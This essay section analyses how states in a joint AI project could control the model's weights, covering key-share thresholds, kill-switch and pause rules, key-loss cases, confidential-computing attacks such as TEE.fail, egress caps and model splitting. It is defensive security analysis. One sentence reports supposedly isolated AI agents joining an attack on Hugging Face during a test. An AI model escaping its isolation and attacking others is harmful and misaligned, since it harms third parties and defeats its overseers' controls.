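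Some uses fall between deployment and publication. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that the members of a joint project among allies could securely transfer the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each country. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that could encrypt weights so that only certain other chips can decrypt them. If licensees have to use such chips, the transfer resembles a deployment, and six states seem enough. If they receive the weights unencrypted, every licensee can leak or publish the model, so the threshold should be the same as for publication.

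Such chips would follow rules that someone must be able to update, and the paper mentions "a quorum of states" as one possibility. That quorum should be at least as large as the largest one the rules require for any action. If publication needs eight signatures but six states can change the rules, those six can remove the requirement.

### How many states should be able to stop a model?

There is a case for a low threshold for stopping a deployment, because a deployment can do harm within hours and a stop is usually reversible. If each of nine states independently has a 50% chance of noticing a danger in time, the chance that at least one notices is 99.8%. The chance is 98% for at least two states and 75% for at least four. A low threshold also protects members against a powerful partner that has most of the others on its side. MacAskill would give the leaders of all the founding members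 access to kill switches in the data centres, though he doesn't say whether one leader could use them alone.

The strongest objection to letting any state stop the model at any time is that it gives every state a veto. Each deployment would need the continuing consent of all nine, whatever the threshold for approving it. A government could use its veto to demand money or concessions in an unrelated dispute. Stopping the model may also do serious damage once hospitals or armed forces depend on it.

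A rival power could also steal the keys used to stop the model. If each state's stop key has a 5% chance of being stolen, the chance that a thief can halt the model is 37% when one key is enough, 7.1% when two are needed and 0.06% when four are needed.

The states can reduce this conflict by separating a short pause from a permanent stop. Two states could pause the model for a week, which catches most emergencies and prevents one state from acting on a whim. Ending the deployment would take four, the same number that could have blocked its approval in the first place. If fewer than four supported this, the model would resume when the week was over. A possible set of thresholds is:

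| Act | States required |
|---|---|
| Pause for one week | 2 |
| End a deployment | 4 |
| Decrypt, test or deploy | 6 |
| Publish, or give plaintext copies to licensees | 8, enforced only by signatures |
| Change these thresholds | 8 |

Two states could still keep the model offline by calling a new pause every week, so the treaty would have to limit how often the same states can call one, for example to once per release order. Short release orders also help, because a deployment then ends unless six states renew it. But each renewal gives states another chance to bargain, so orders for services that many people rely on should probably last months rather than days.

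## What happens if key holders lose their shares?

If key holders lose more than n − m shares (for example, four of nine when the threshold is six), the loss is permanent. The owners still have the encrypted file, but Shamir's scheme guarantees that no amount of computing power will let them, or a thief, recover the key from the remaining shares.

With threshold ElGamal, a large quantum computer could still recover the key, but the members can't rely on a machine that doesn't exist yet. Once it does exist, thieves can also use it to recover the key.

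The realistic remedies are another copy of the model or another training run. Abecassis and colleagues put the cost of a leading run at about $0.5 billion in 2025, and repeating one would also take months. Training could resume from an earlier checkpoint, but only if that checkpoint had its own wrapping key and the states kept the shares of that key on separate devices, so that a single failure would not destroy them all.

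### The IACR election of 2025

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a group of professional cryptographers, had this problem in 2025. It elects its board with Helios, an online system that encrypts the votes, and that year three director and four officer posts were open. Turner's *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* says voting ran from 17 October to 16 November, although an earlier IACR notice had scheduled it for 13 October to 14 November.

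The three members of the election committee were trustees, each holding part of the key material. The IACR explained in a statement on 21 November that all three had to contribute a decryption share, so that no two could collude to read individual votes or determine the outcome. One trustee irretrievably lost his private key, which the association called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". The other two had uploaded their decryption shares, but nobody could compute the result without the third.

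The IACR voided the election and scheduled a new one for 21 November to 20 December, with the same candidates and electoral roll. The trustee resigned from that role. For the rerun, the IACR announced a 2-of-3 threshold and a written procedure for trustees to follow before and during the election.

The new 2-of-3 threshold lets two trustees collude, which the original 3-of-3 threshold prevented. Readers pointed this out in the comments on Schneier's (2025) report of the case, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. One proposed 3-of-5 instead, which seems better because it still stops any two trustees from colluding and is less likely to fail. If each trustee has an independent 5% chance of losing a key, a 3-of-3 election fails 14% of the time, a 2-of-3 election 0.7% and a 3-of-5 election 0.1%.

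The IACR could ask its members to vote again, which took about a month, but a joint AI project that lost too many key shares would have to pay to train its model again.

### How a state loses a share

HSMs fail, and a false alarm from a tamper sensor can erase the keys. An official may forget the passphrase that unlocks a backup, or change it without telling anyone. Custodians die or are dismissed, sometimes abruptly and with little wish to help their successors. In a war, a missile may hit the building, or the staff may destroy the share before enemy troops arrive. Over a project of ten or twenty years, the most likely cause may be a change of government with no handover, after which a new minister has a device in a safe and nobody left in the ministry knows what it is for.

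Spare copies don't help if one mistake affects all of them. In March 2026, officials in the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt could not open an electronic ballot box containing 2,048 votes, mostly from Swiss citizens living abroad. They tried three USB sticks and none worked, a government spokesman told Swissinfo (*E-voting debacle in Basel*). The ballot box had two digital keys, and the canton kept three copies of each. But reading the sticks required a further code, which worked before the vote and then stopped working, according to Swissinfo's *Que pensent les spécialistes du mystère de l'urne de vote électronique verrouillée*. Two security experts thought that someone might have forgotten or changed the code, or that it might have expired, in which case more sticks would not have helped. Another possibility was a fault in copying data to the sticks.

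### Lost or withheld?

Swissinfo's *Basel e-voting glitch leaves 2,000 votes uncounted* reported that Basel's prosecutors opened a criminal investigation after police specialists found grounds for an initial suspicion of electoral fraud. Even the authority that owned the sticks could not immediately tell an accident from sabotage. Foreign governments would know much less about a share held in another country's ministry. In the IACR's case, anyone could see on the Helios website that one decryption share was missing, but they had to rely on the association's explanation of why.

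States would have motives to misreport whether they have lost their shares. A government that wants to block a release without offending its allies can claim that its HSM has failed. A government that has lost its share may prefer to say it is voting no, because admitting the loss would be embarrassing and would reveal that the project is closer to a lockout.

The members should replace a lost share but respect a refusal, so they need a way to tell them apart. Offering a replacement would largely achieve this. A state that has lost its share can accept. A state that falsely claimed a loss must either accept and then vote openly, or decline, which the treaty could count as a refusal. The other members will know whether the state is willing to take part, though they may never learn what happened to the device.

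### Two copies in every state

The obvious protection against loss is a backup. Suppose that every state keeps two copies of its share at different sites, and that each copy carries an independent 5% risk of loss and an independent 5% risk of theft. The state loses its share only if both copies disappear, which has a chance of 0.05² = 0.25%. But a thief needs only one of them, and the chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. The binomial formulas from the previous section then give:

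| Each of nine states keeps | Threshold | Thefts per million | Lockouts per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 6 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Two copies | 6 | 56 | 0.005 |
| Two copies | 7 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Two copies | 8 | 0.07 | 220 |
| Three pieces, any two of which suffice | 6 | 0.00001 | 0.3 |

If the threshold stays at six, the backups nearly eliminate lockout but make theft almost fifty times as likely. This reduces the expected harm only if a theft would be less than about 12 times as bad as a lockout. States that preferred a threshold of six to one of five on the earlier figures must think a theft more than 19 times as bad, so they should reject backups at this threshold.

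They would do better to raise the threshold at the same time. With two copies and a threshold of eight, both theft and lockout are less likely than with one copy and a threshold of six. But backups protect only against loss, so with a threshold of eight, any two states can still block the project by refusing. A threshold of seven looks like the better compromise.

The last row of the table assumes that every state divides its share among three agencies, as suggested earlier for the United States. This lowers the risks of both loss and theft, because a state can lose one piece without harm and a thief gains nothing by stealing only one. However, each release requires more coordination within the state, and agencies of one government are seldom as independent as the calculation assumes.

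Basel's experience suggests similar caution about the two-copy figures. If there is an additional 1% chance that a single mistake ruins both of a state's copies, the risk of lockout with a threshold of six rises about 600-fold, to 2.9 per million, which is still far below the 640 per million with one copy each. To keep the risk that low, each state should use a different passphrase, make of device and set of custodians for its second copy.

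### Neutral holders and second quorums

The members could deposit a tenth share with a neutral party, such as Switzerland or an international court, instead of having every state keep a backup. Lockout would then take five lost shares instead of four. The chance of lockout would fall from 640 to 64 per million, while the chance of theft would rise from 1.2 to 2.8 per million.

These numbers understate the political risk, because the spare share works like a tenth vote. Five states that can't find a sixth could pressure the neutral holder or break into its safe. The treaty can forbid the holder to use the spare unless a member has lost its share, but the cryptography can't enforce that rule, and the holder may be unable to tell a loss from a refusal.

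The data key can also be encrypted a second time, for a different quorum. If nine other custodians hold the second set of shares under the same six-of-nine rule, lockout occurs only if both quorums fail, which has a chance of 0.4 per million. The chance of theft doubles to 2.3 per million, since a thief can attack either quorum. Storing a second copy of the encrypted checkpoint elsewhere also protects against losing the file, which key shares cannot restore.

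This arrangement is only as secure as the weaker quorum. If the second group used a 2-of-3 quorum, the chance of theft would be more than 7,000 per million, however carefully the nine states guarded their own shares. The second group could also approve a release that the first had refused. The safest option would therefore be to give the second set of shares to different agencies within the same nine states.

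### Drills and replacements

Both neutral holders and backups work better if the states find out about losses early. Suppose each state has a 1% chance per year of losing its share. If nobody checks for ten years, the chance that at least four shares are missing by then is 0.7%. If the states test every share once a year and replace any that are gone, the chance of lockout over the ten years falls to about 0.0012%.

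Holders of DNSSEC recovery shares already have to prove once a year that they still have their shares. In an AI project, each state could decrypt its part of a worthless test file, using its main device one year and its backup the next. A recent success would also make a sudden claim of loss less believable, though a device can fail soon after passing a test.

Drills give thieves an opportunity because they take backups out of their safes on a predictable date. A dishonest organiser could also submit a real checkpoint's wrapped key in place of the test file. Each state's device should therefore check that the ciphertext carries a drill label, protected by the kind of proof Shoup and Gennaro describe.

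When a drill reveals a loss, any m of the remaining holders can restore the missing share. In the 3-of-5 example, suppose that state 5 has lost its share, which was 1. States 1, 2 and 3 hold 64, 3 and 53. To find the value of the polynomial at 5 instead of 0, they use the multipliers 3, −8 and 6:

3 × 64 − 8 × 3 + 6 × 53 = 486 = 1 (modulo 97).

Holders who rebuild a lost share have to mask their contributions with random numbers that cancel out in the sum, because anyone who saw enough of the shares could compute the secret. The states should replace the first lost share soon, because once three shares are missing in a six-of-nine quorum, all six remaining holders have to cooperate, and any of them could demand something in return.

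State 5 gets its old share back, rather than a new one, in case it only pretended to lose it. Receiving the same number again would then gain it nothing. If the others gave it a new point on the curve, such as f(6), it would hold two shares and need only one partner instead of two.

A replacement share can go to the wrong person. After a coup, two governments may each claim to be the member that lost its share. If a thief took the device holding the share, restoring the same share leaves the thief with a working copy. In that case, the members need to issue new shares to everyone and destroy the old ones, a procedure called resharing.

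### Deleting a model by destroying its keys

The members may sometimes want to make a model permanently unusable, for example if tests show that it is too dangerous to keep. Destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, while finding all the copies in nine countries' archives would be slow and uncertain. Engineers call this cryptographic erasure and use it routinely on old disks.

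With a threshold of six, any four of the nine states can make the weights unrecoverable by destroying their shares, even if the other five object. A state that refuses to approve a release can later change its mind, but destroying the shares is permanent. The treaty can require a larger majority for deletion, but the cryptography can't enforce this. Giving a tenth share to a neutral holder would raise the number needed to five. If a second quorum could also recover the weights, its members would have to destroy enough of their shares too.

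The erased file stays secret only while the encryption holds, because someone may have stored a copy. In November 2026, rumours spread that AI companies had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break the widely used RSA encryption. Mediasat's *Cryptographers form a group to help respond if internet encryption is broken* (2026) found no official announcement or published result supporting them. AES, which encrypts the checkpoint itself, doesn't depend on factoring. The strongest AES result Mediasat mentions is a faster attack on a version of AES-128 with seven rounds of encryption instead of ten. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model produced the attack, and Anthropic says it threatens no system in use.

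Newer public-key methods may be less dependable. The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) reports that the same model found an attack on HAWK, a proposed quantum-resistant signature scheme, and that HAWK's designers later withdrew the scheme. A broken signature scheme would not expose a data key, but the public-key encryption around that key could fail similarly. The members should therefore erase the wrapped data keys along with the shares. Anyone who had stored only the encrypted checkpoint would then have to break AES-256.

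If four of the nine states destroy their shares, the other five cannot recover the key. This makes destruction easier to verify, since a government that has destroyed its own share needs to trust only three others to have done the same. If each state independently had a 20% chance of secretly keeping its share, the chance that at least six did so, enough to recover the key, would be 0.3%. If each had a 50% chance, it would be 25%.

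Inspectors can watch a state shred its HSM, but they can't prove that nobody made a backup years earlier. Destroying the shares also doesn't stop anyone who has already copied the data key or the plaintext weights from using the model. The training computers had both, and every approved release gave them to more machines. Fine-tuned versions are separate files with their own keys. Deletion is most credible for a checkpoint that no quorum has ever opened, provided that the training site kept nothing. If a model has served users for a year, the other members have to trust the host state's claim that it has deleted the model, even after every share is destroyed.

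## What protects the weights once they are decrypted in accelerator memory?

Destroying or withholding key shares affects only encrypted files. An operator that can read the accelerators' memory while a model is training or answering questions can copy the plaintext weights without using any key shares.

### From the first training step to a served answer

Training begins with random weights, which are worthless. The accelerators then read the weights from memory, run the model on a batch of data, calculate how to change the weights to improve the result, and write the new values back, repeating this cycle many thousands of times. A large model doesn't fit on one accelerator, so engineers spread it over a group, and several groups usually work on different data at the same time. Several complete copies of the model may therefore exist at once, all in plaintext because the circuits that do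 the arithmetic need the actual numbers.

The table shows where the weights are readable in an ordinary data centre and in one that uses confidential computing, which isolates a running program from the machine's operator.

| Stage | Ordinary machines | Confidential computing on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Training step, in accelerator memory | Plaintext | Plaintext, but closed to the operator's software |
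| Transfer between accelerators in one server | Plaintext | Encrypted |
| Saving a checkpoint, in main memory | Plaintext until the training software encrypts it | Encrypted memory |
| Checkpoint in storage | Ciphertext | Ciphertext |
| Loading a released model | Plaintext in main memory and on the way to the accelerator | Encrypted memory and link |
| Answering a user, in accelerator memory | Plaintext | Plaintext, but closed to the operator's software |

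On ordinary machines, the training computer first encrypts the weights when it saves a checkpoint. An administrator with full access to that computer can copy the weights just before they are encrypted, or copy the newly generated data key. The host state could therefore have the finished model before any member has used its key share.

It may even acquire copies without trying. When a program crashes, the machine may write the contents of its memory to a file for engineers to study. Engineers also make compressed versions for serving users and keep spare copies for tests. Many of these files are nearly as valuable as the checkpoint, and the quorum protects them only if someone remembers to encrypt them.

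Under the sample release order, the machines have the data key and the weights by the evening of 1 March. A government that changes its mind on 3 March can refuse future requests, but withholding its key share has no effect on the copies the machines already have.

Computing on weights that stay encrypted or divided would avoid exposing them in memory, but it would be much slower or much less convenient. Confidential computing is already on the market, and existing AI programs can run on it almost unchanged.

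### How a machine proves what it is running

The operator of a server can normally read everything on it, usually through the hypervisor, a program that divides one server into several virtual machines. Confidential computing takes this ability away from the hypervisor and the operator's other software. On NVIDIA's accelerators, a release to such a machine could go as follows:

1. The server's main processor starts a confidential virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that never leaves the processor.
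2. The accelerator starts in confidential mode. It blocks outside access to most of its controls and to a protected region of its memory.
3. The virtual machine and the accelerator agree on temporary keys and encrypt the data they exchange.
4. Both chips sign attestation reports. The processor's report contains a hash of the software in the virtual machine, and the accelerator's report contains hashes of its firmware and settings.
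5. Each state's decryption device compares the reports with the release order. If they match, it encrypts its partial decryption with a public key that the virtual machine has generated and the processor's report includes.
6. The virtual machine derives the data key, decrypts the checkpoint and sends the weights to the accelerator over the encrypted link.

The decryption devices should include a new random number in each request, which the chips include in their signed reports. Otherwise the operator could change the software and submit an old report. The devices should also reject accelerators whose reports show they are in developer mode. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that this mode keeps the encryption but gives access to performance counters, from which an attacker might infer what a program is doing.

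An attestation report identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. If the approved program has a command for exporting the weights, the operator can use it, and the report will still be correct. The states have to read the source code and compile it themselves, as they do for their HSMs.

They can check much less of what happens inside the accelerator. NVIDIA keeps most of the design secret, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025) had to reconstruct it from patents, driver code and experiments. The researchers read all of the roughly 4.2 million addresses through which a host can reach an H100's controls. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values. NVIDIA doesn't publish what most of these controls do, so outsiders can't tell whether those 1,042 matter.

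### Which parts are encrypted

During a calculation, the weights are in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips in the same package as the processor that does the arithmetic. The latest three generations of NVIDIA's data centre accelerators compare as follows:

| Generation | Link to main processor | Links between accelerators | HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100) | Encrypted | Not encrypted | Not encrypted |
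| Blackwell (B200) | Encrypted | Encrypted, for up to eight accelerators | Probably not encrypted |
| Rubin | Encrypted | Encrypted, across a rack of 72 | Unclear |

Nertney and Mandakolathur confirm that the links changed from Hopper to Blackwell. NVIDIA left the H100's HBM unencrypted because it considers connections inside the package safe from common physical attack tools.

Weights are probably unencrypted in the memory of Blackwell GPUs, though sources disagree. Gu and colleagues, who studied the security design, write that code and data must ultimately be in plaintext in the accelerator's memory. NVIDIA's release notes also suggest this. They mention encrypted traffic to memory for one Blackwell model, the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips are outside the package and therefore easier to reach. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell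 GPUs*, write that the weights stay encrypted even in accelerator memory, but they work for a company called Confidential.ai, and they measured speed and explicitly did not audit security.

StorageReview reports that Rubin encrypts data in transit on every bus across the rack. This protects the weights on the links, but they may still be unencrypted inside HBM. States should assume that they are unencrypted there until NVIDIA clearly says otherwise.

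### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid ran the same models with and without confidential computing on a server with eight B200 accelerators. With well-configured software, confidential computing made serving users about 1 to 3% slower. With standard software, serving was 30 to 40% slower in some tests, mainly because the accelerator had to wait while each new piece of text was copied to the main processor. Better software removed most of that delay. Confidential computing also made loading data into an accelerator about fifteen times slower, but a model that stays in memory needs loading only once.

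Training on the eight accelerators took about 10 to 13% longer, or 24% longer with a more compact 8-bit number format. If costs rise in proportion, 10 to 13% would add $50 million to $65 million to the cost of a $500 million training run. States that fear losing the model to a partner should find this affordable.

Scale is a bigger problem, because eight B200s have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory, too little for the two-terabyte model in the earlier example. The operator could store each weight in one byte instead of two, or spread the model over two servers. But confidential mode blocks the direct path between accelerators in different servers, so data has to travel through the main processors. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how much time this adds.

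A large training run uses thousands of servers that constantly exchange data, so measurements on one server are a poor guide to the whole run. A Rubin rack has about 20 terabytes of HBM, which is plenty to serve the example model, but a large training run would still need many racks.

If the project trained on ordinary machines and used confidential computing only for deployment, the host would have months to copy the weights before the protection began.

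### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on trusted execution environments, a general term for protected areas such as confidential virtual machines. The researchers placed a device between a server's processor and its memory modules and recorded the traffic. The equipment cost under $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025), and the attack requires physical access to the server (SecurityWeek).

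The traffic was encrypted, but as SC Media explains, Intel and AMD use a deterministic method, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can see when values repeat and sometimes infer secrets from the pattern. Varying the ciphertext with every write would prevent this but need more memory and time. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted model weights from patterns in ciphertext.

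TEE.fail extracted attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines that still had trusted status. Anyone with such a key can sign a false report that a program is running in a protected virtual machine. TEE.fail also used the stolen keys to defeat NVIDIA's confidential computing. The attack didn't read HBM, but it let AI workloads run without any protection and still pass the attestation checks.

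An attack of this kind would bypass the quorum without touching a key share. The states would receive reports that looked valid, and six of them would send their partial decryptions to a computer that the host could read freely. The thief needs to compromise only one machine, because each machine that opens the checkpoint receives the whole data key. If each of the 32 machines named in the sample release order had an independent 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one was would be about 27%.

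Other attacks since the beginning of 2025 differ in what the attacker needs:

| Attack | What it broke | Cost of equipment | Physical access | Makers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD microcode flaw, February 2025 | AMD's signature check on processor updates | None beyond a computer | No, but administrator rights | Update |
| Battering RAM and WireTap, autumn 2025 | Intel and AMD protections on servers with older DDR4 memory | About $50 and under $1,000 | Yes | Outside the intended protection |
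| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel and AMD protections on servers with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Yes | No fix planned |
| StackWarp, January 2026 | Isolation of virtual machines on AMD processors | None beyond a computer | No, but control of the host's software | Update |

The chipmakers released updates to stop the software attacks, but these help only if the states check that the operator has installed them. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to address TEE.fail, and both companies consider such physical attacks outside what their products are meant to stop.

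Gu and colleagues found milder flaws in the H100 itself. NVIDIA encrypts the contents of commands to the accelerator but leaves some of their metadata readable, so a hostile host could see which operations are under way and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop some of them. The duration of large transfers also reveals their size. The researchers recommended encrypting the metadata and reported all their findings to NVIDIA. None of the flaws exposed weights, but the experiments covered a single accelerator of an older generation.

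### When the operator is a government

The makers' position is reasonable for their usual customers. A hospital that rents computers from a cloud company mainly worries about hackers, the company's other customers and a dishonest administrator. The cloud company guards its building and would lose business if its staff were caught attaching devices to the memory.

In a joint AI project, the party most likely to attack the machines may own the building that houses them. A government in that position has physical access and can easily afford a thousand dollars' worth of equipment. It can also buy identical servers to practise on, take a machine away for "repair", and order its contractors to keep quiet. The other members therefore have most reason to fear the physical attacks that Intel and AMD exclude from their threat models.

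NVIDIA aims to protect against some physical attacks but not others. In August 2025, two months before TEE.fail appeared, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal, giving devices attached to memory connections as an example, but excluded "sophisticated physical attacks". TEE.fail used such a device on the main processor's memory, and the accelerator relies on that processor for its own protection.

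Gu and colleagues list probing HBM inside the package among the excluded attacks, describing it as technically challenging and highly likely to damage the chip permanently. That risk would deter a thief with one chip, but a government can afford to ruin many. Suppose each attempt to extract the identity key from a $40,000 accelerator has a 5% chance of success and otherwise destroys the accelerator. Sixty attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one key, for $2.4 million. The 5% is illustrative, and the true chance may be far lower, but even a thousand attempts would cost less than a tenth as much as a $0.5 billion training run.

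In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) similarly describe confidential computing as a way for countries to test each other's models without revealing them, but warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. They add that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Confidential computing is still worth having in a joint project because it forces a dishonest host to physically open servers instead of typing a command, and inspectors can watch for that.

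### The chip maker's signing keys

Even when nine states sign a release order, attestation depends on the signatures of two or three companies. NVIDIA gives each accelerator a unique identity key at the factory and certifies it. Gu and colleagues describe how a verifier follows a chain of five certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier then checks with an NVIDIA server whether any certificate has been revoked, and downloads the correct firmware measurements from another NVIDIA service. The accelerator accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

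Whoever controls these keys and services has considerable power over the quorum:

| What someone controls | What they could do |
|---|---|
| Root key for certificates | Certify a fake accelerator that exists only as software on an ordinary computer |
| Firmware signing key and reference measurements | Install firmware that leaks weights, and have it pass attestation |
| Revocation service | Declare genuine accelerators invalid and so halt releases |

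None of this lets the maker, or a government that can compel it, decrypt a stored checkpoint directly, because six of the nine states still have to contribute partial decryptions. But the next time the states approve a routine test, the data key could go to a machine that only appears to be genuine, allowing the maker or that government to steal the weights. Either could also use the revocation service to block releases, which would otherwise require four states to refuse.

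NVIDIA, Intel and AMD are all American companies. If the United States could compel them to sign what it wanted, it would have much more influence than its one key share in nine gives it. It would gain the most as host, because a forged report would let it divert the data key to a machine it already controlled.

A maker can also lose this control by accident. The AMD flaw of February 2025 arose because AMD protected its processor updates with an unsuitable hash function and an example key from a public NIST document. Google's researchers could therefore create updates that the processors accepted as AMD's own.

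To limit the maker's power, inspectors from several member states can record each accelerator's identity key when they install it. The decryption devices can then reject every other accelerator, even if it is certified. This blocks an accelerator with a newly invented identity, but not someone who copied a real key at the factory. The states can also keep their own list of approved firmware measurements and require a vote before any update, although, as with HSMs, delaying updates leaves known flaws unpatched.

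Buying accelerators from several makers helps much less than it does with HSMs, because a single accelerator with a backdoor can reveal the entire model rather than just one share. Choosing one well-inspected design is therefore safer than letting each data centre use a different one.

Requiring valid reports from both the main processor and the accelerator is a partial safeguard if different companies make them, though TEE.fail shows that breaking one of them can be enough. NVIDIA's newest systems weaken this safeguard. NVIDIA says the Rubin platform's new Vera processor supports confidential computing, which its earlier Grace processor did not. A Rubin rack can therefore work without an Intel or AMD processor, in which case NVIDIA alone would vouch for both chips.

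### Limiting what can leave the building

If the hardware can't fully protect the weights, the members have to make them hard to remove from the data centre. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside and monitoring the data centre closely. They also discuss limiting how fast data can flow in and out of a group of chips, so that the connection is fast enough for a model's answers but too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a larger training run.

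Such limits work especially well on a server that only answers questions, because text is tiny compared with weights. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, eight accelerators produced about 5,700 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, or 23 kilobytes per second at roughly four bytes per token. If the members capped the server's outgoing traffic at this rate, sending out two terabytes would take about 1,000 days, even if the server sent nothing else.

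A thief who compressed each weight from sixteen bits to four would need 250 days, but the model would lose some quality. A hundred servers, each with the same allowance, could send the compressed model in two and a half days. A large service therefore also needs a check that its responses are real answers rather than disguised weights. For example, inspectors could rerun a random sample of requests on their own machine and compare the outputs.

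Because the host state may run the network, the cap should be set by physical hardware where possible, such as a slow cable that inspectors can see. A network setting is much easier to change unnoticed.

Training needs different treatment because the accelerators have to exchange large amounts of data with one another. The members can therefore limit traffic only at the boundary of the whole site, which is possible when training happens in one place. If the project spreads training over several countries, it needs fast connections between them, and those connections can also carry the weights out.

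Limits on outgoing data also guard against the model itself. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test.

### Enclosures and joint guards

AI servers could have tamper-resistant enclosures like those of HSMs. Scher and Thiergart discuss a secure processor that would supervise each AI chip inside an enclosure. The enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. They estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

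An HSM is small and rarely needs attention, but an AI server breaks down more often and needs thick power cables, and often pipes for liquid cooling, that must pass through the enclosure. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day, when it trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 accelerators in 2024, mostly because of hardware faults. At the same rate per accelerator, the 32 machines in the sample order, with eight accelerators each, would have an interruption about every eight days.

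If every repair erased the keys and required six governments to approve a new release, the model would often be offline. It would be better to list spare machines in the release order from the start. When a machine fails, a spare takes over, and technicians repair the broken one after it has lost its keys and memory contents. Inspectors check it before it returns to service.

Repairs need supervision because they are the easiest excuse for opening a server. The project could require technicians from at least two member states to be present, including one from the Five Eyes and one from the chip-supply states if it wanted to guard against collusion within a bloc. Cameras could send their pictures directly to all nine capitals. Numbered seals on the racks, like those nuclear inspectors have long used on stored material, would show whether anyone had worked unobserved. Some inspectors should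 live near the site, because attaching a small device takes much less time than organising an international visit.

Joint guards can't defend a building against the host's army, but they make it hard for the host to copy the weights secretly while its partners keep cooperating. If the cameras stop working or someone breaks a seal, the other members can refuse the next release order and treat the current model as stolen.

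### RAND's security levels

RAND, an American research organisation, published the most widely used scale for this kind of security in *Securing AI Model Weights* in 2024. Each level describes the attackers that a system can probably stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional individuals and small groups looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised criminals and insiders |
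| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

For the top level, RAND assumes an attack by up to about a thousand experts over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion. The measures it considers necessary include isolated networks and physical limits on outgoing data. It also calls for new hardware that would guard weights while letting users query the model, much as an HSM guards a key while letting its owner sign with it. Confidential computing is a step towards such hardware but still falls far short, as the TEE.fail attack showed for under $1,000. The SL5 Task Force, a separate group, has since begun writing more detailed requirements for the top level.

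In February 2026, Anthropic said that its protections don't cover state attackers capable of novel attacks, which suggests that it was still short of SL5. A joint project would need to reach that level, since rival states would have every reason to make attacking it a top priority.

Even SL5 would not be enough by itself. In its scale, RAND assumes that the data centre's operator wants to keep the weights safe, and it counts insiders as a threat to the operator. If the host state alone ran a data centre at SL5, it could protect all nine members from foreign spies but leave the other eight exposed to the host. Those eight would have to control some of the guards, the network equipment and the keys to the enclosures, and the host would have to let foreign inspectors refuse entry to its own technicians.

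## Can a model run without its weights ever being in one place?

The host state is hard to guard against because a complete, readable copy of the model is on its territory. The states could avoid this by dividing the model so that each computes with its own part and nobody holds the whole. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel and colleagues (2024) use the term "shared model governance" for arrangements in which training or inference (running the finished model) requires every party's agreement.

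With a key quorum, the states consent only once, when a machine opens a checkpoint. Under shared governance, any state can stop the model by switching off its part, so every calculation needs the consent of them all. In the earlier example, this would have let the government that changed its mind on 3 March halt the tests.

As with confidential computing, the protection has to start during training, or the host could keep a complete copy. The states therefore need a method that can train a divided model as well as run one.

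### Splitting by layers

A large model passes its input through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. The numbers that one layer passes to the next are called activations. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting*, most of them at DeepMind, proposed giving each party different layers. With two states, a training step would go as follows:

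1. State A runs a batch of data through its layers and sends the activations to state B.
2. State B runs them through the remaining layers and compares the result with the correct answer.
3. State B works out how to change its own weights. It also sends state A the gradients, which indicate how a change in each activation would affect the error.
4. State A uses the gradients to work out the changes to its weights.

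Answering a user requires only the forward pass, in which the data goes through the layers once. Neither state sends the other any weights, and the arithmetic is the same as on a single machine, so the main drawback is the time spent sending activations back and forth.

### What it costs to replace a missing part

If a state withholds its layers, the others can try to rebuild them. Martic and colleagues call this the model completion problem. They trained a network, reset one part of it (usually a layer) to random values, retrained it, and compared how much training this took with how much the original training took. For the retraining, they had the training data and everything else except the missing weights. They tested two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50, and three systems that learn to play video games, A3C, Rainbow and IMPALA.

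In many settings, regaining full performance took about 40% of the original training. Partial performance often came back much sooner, especially in ResNet50, whose layers add to their input instead of replacing it. Today's language models are built the same way, which is a bad sign for splitting. The number of weights in the missing layer made little difference.

The game-playing systems were harder to repair because, with a layer missing, they played too badly to generate useful experience. Retraining Rainbow was much easier when the retrainer also had its store of past games. A joint project that trains its model by trial and error should therefore guard the records of those trials as well as the weights.

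For a training run that cost $0.5 billion, 40% is $200 million, which eight governments could afford. The actual cost may be lower, because Martic and colleagues describe their figures as upper bounds and think much faster methods probably exist.

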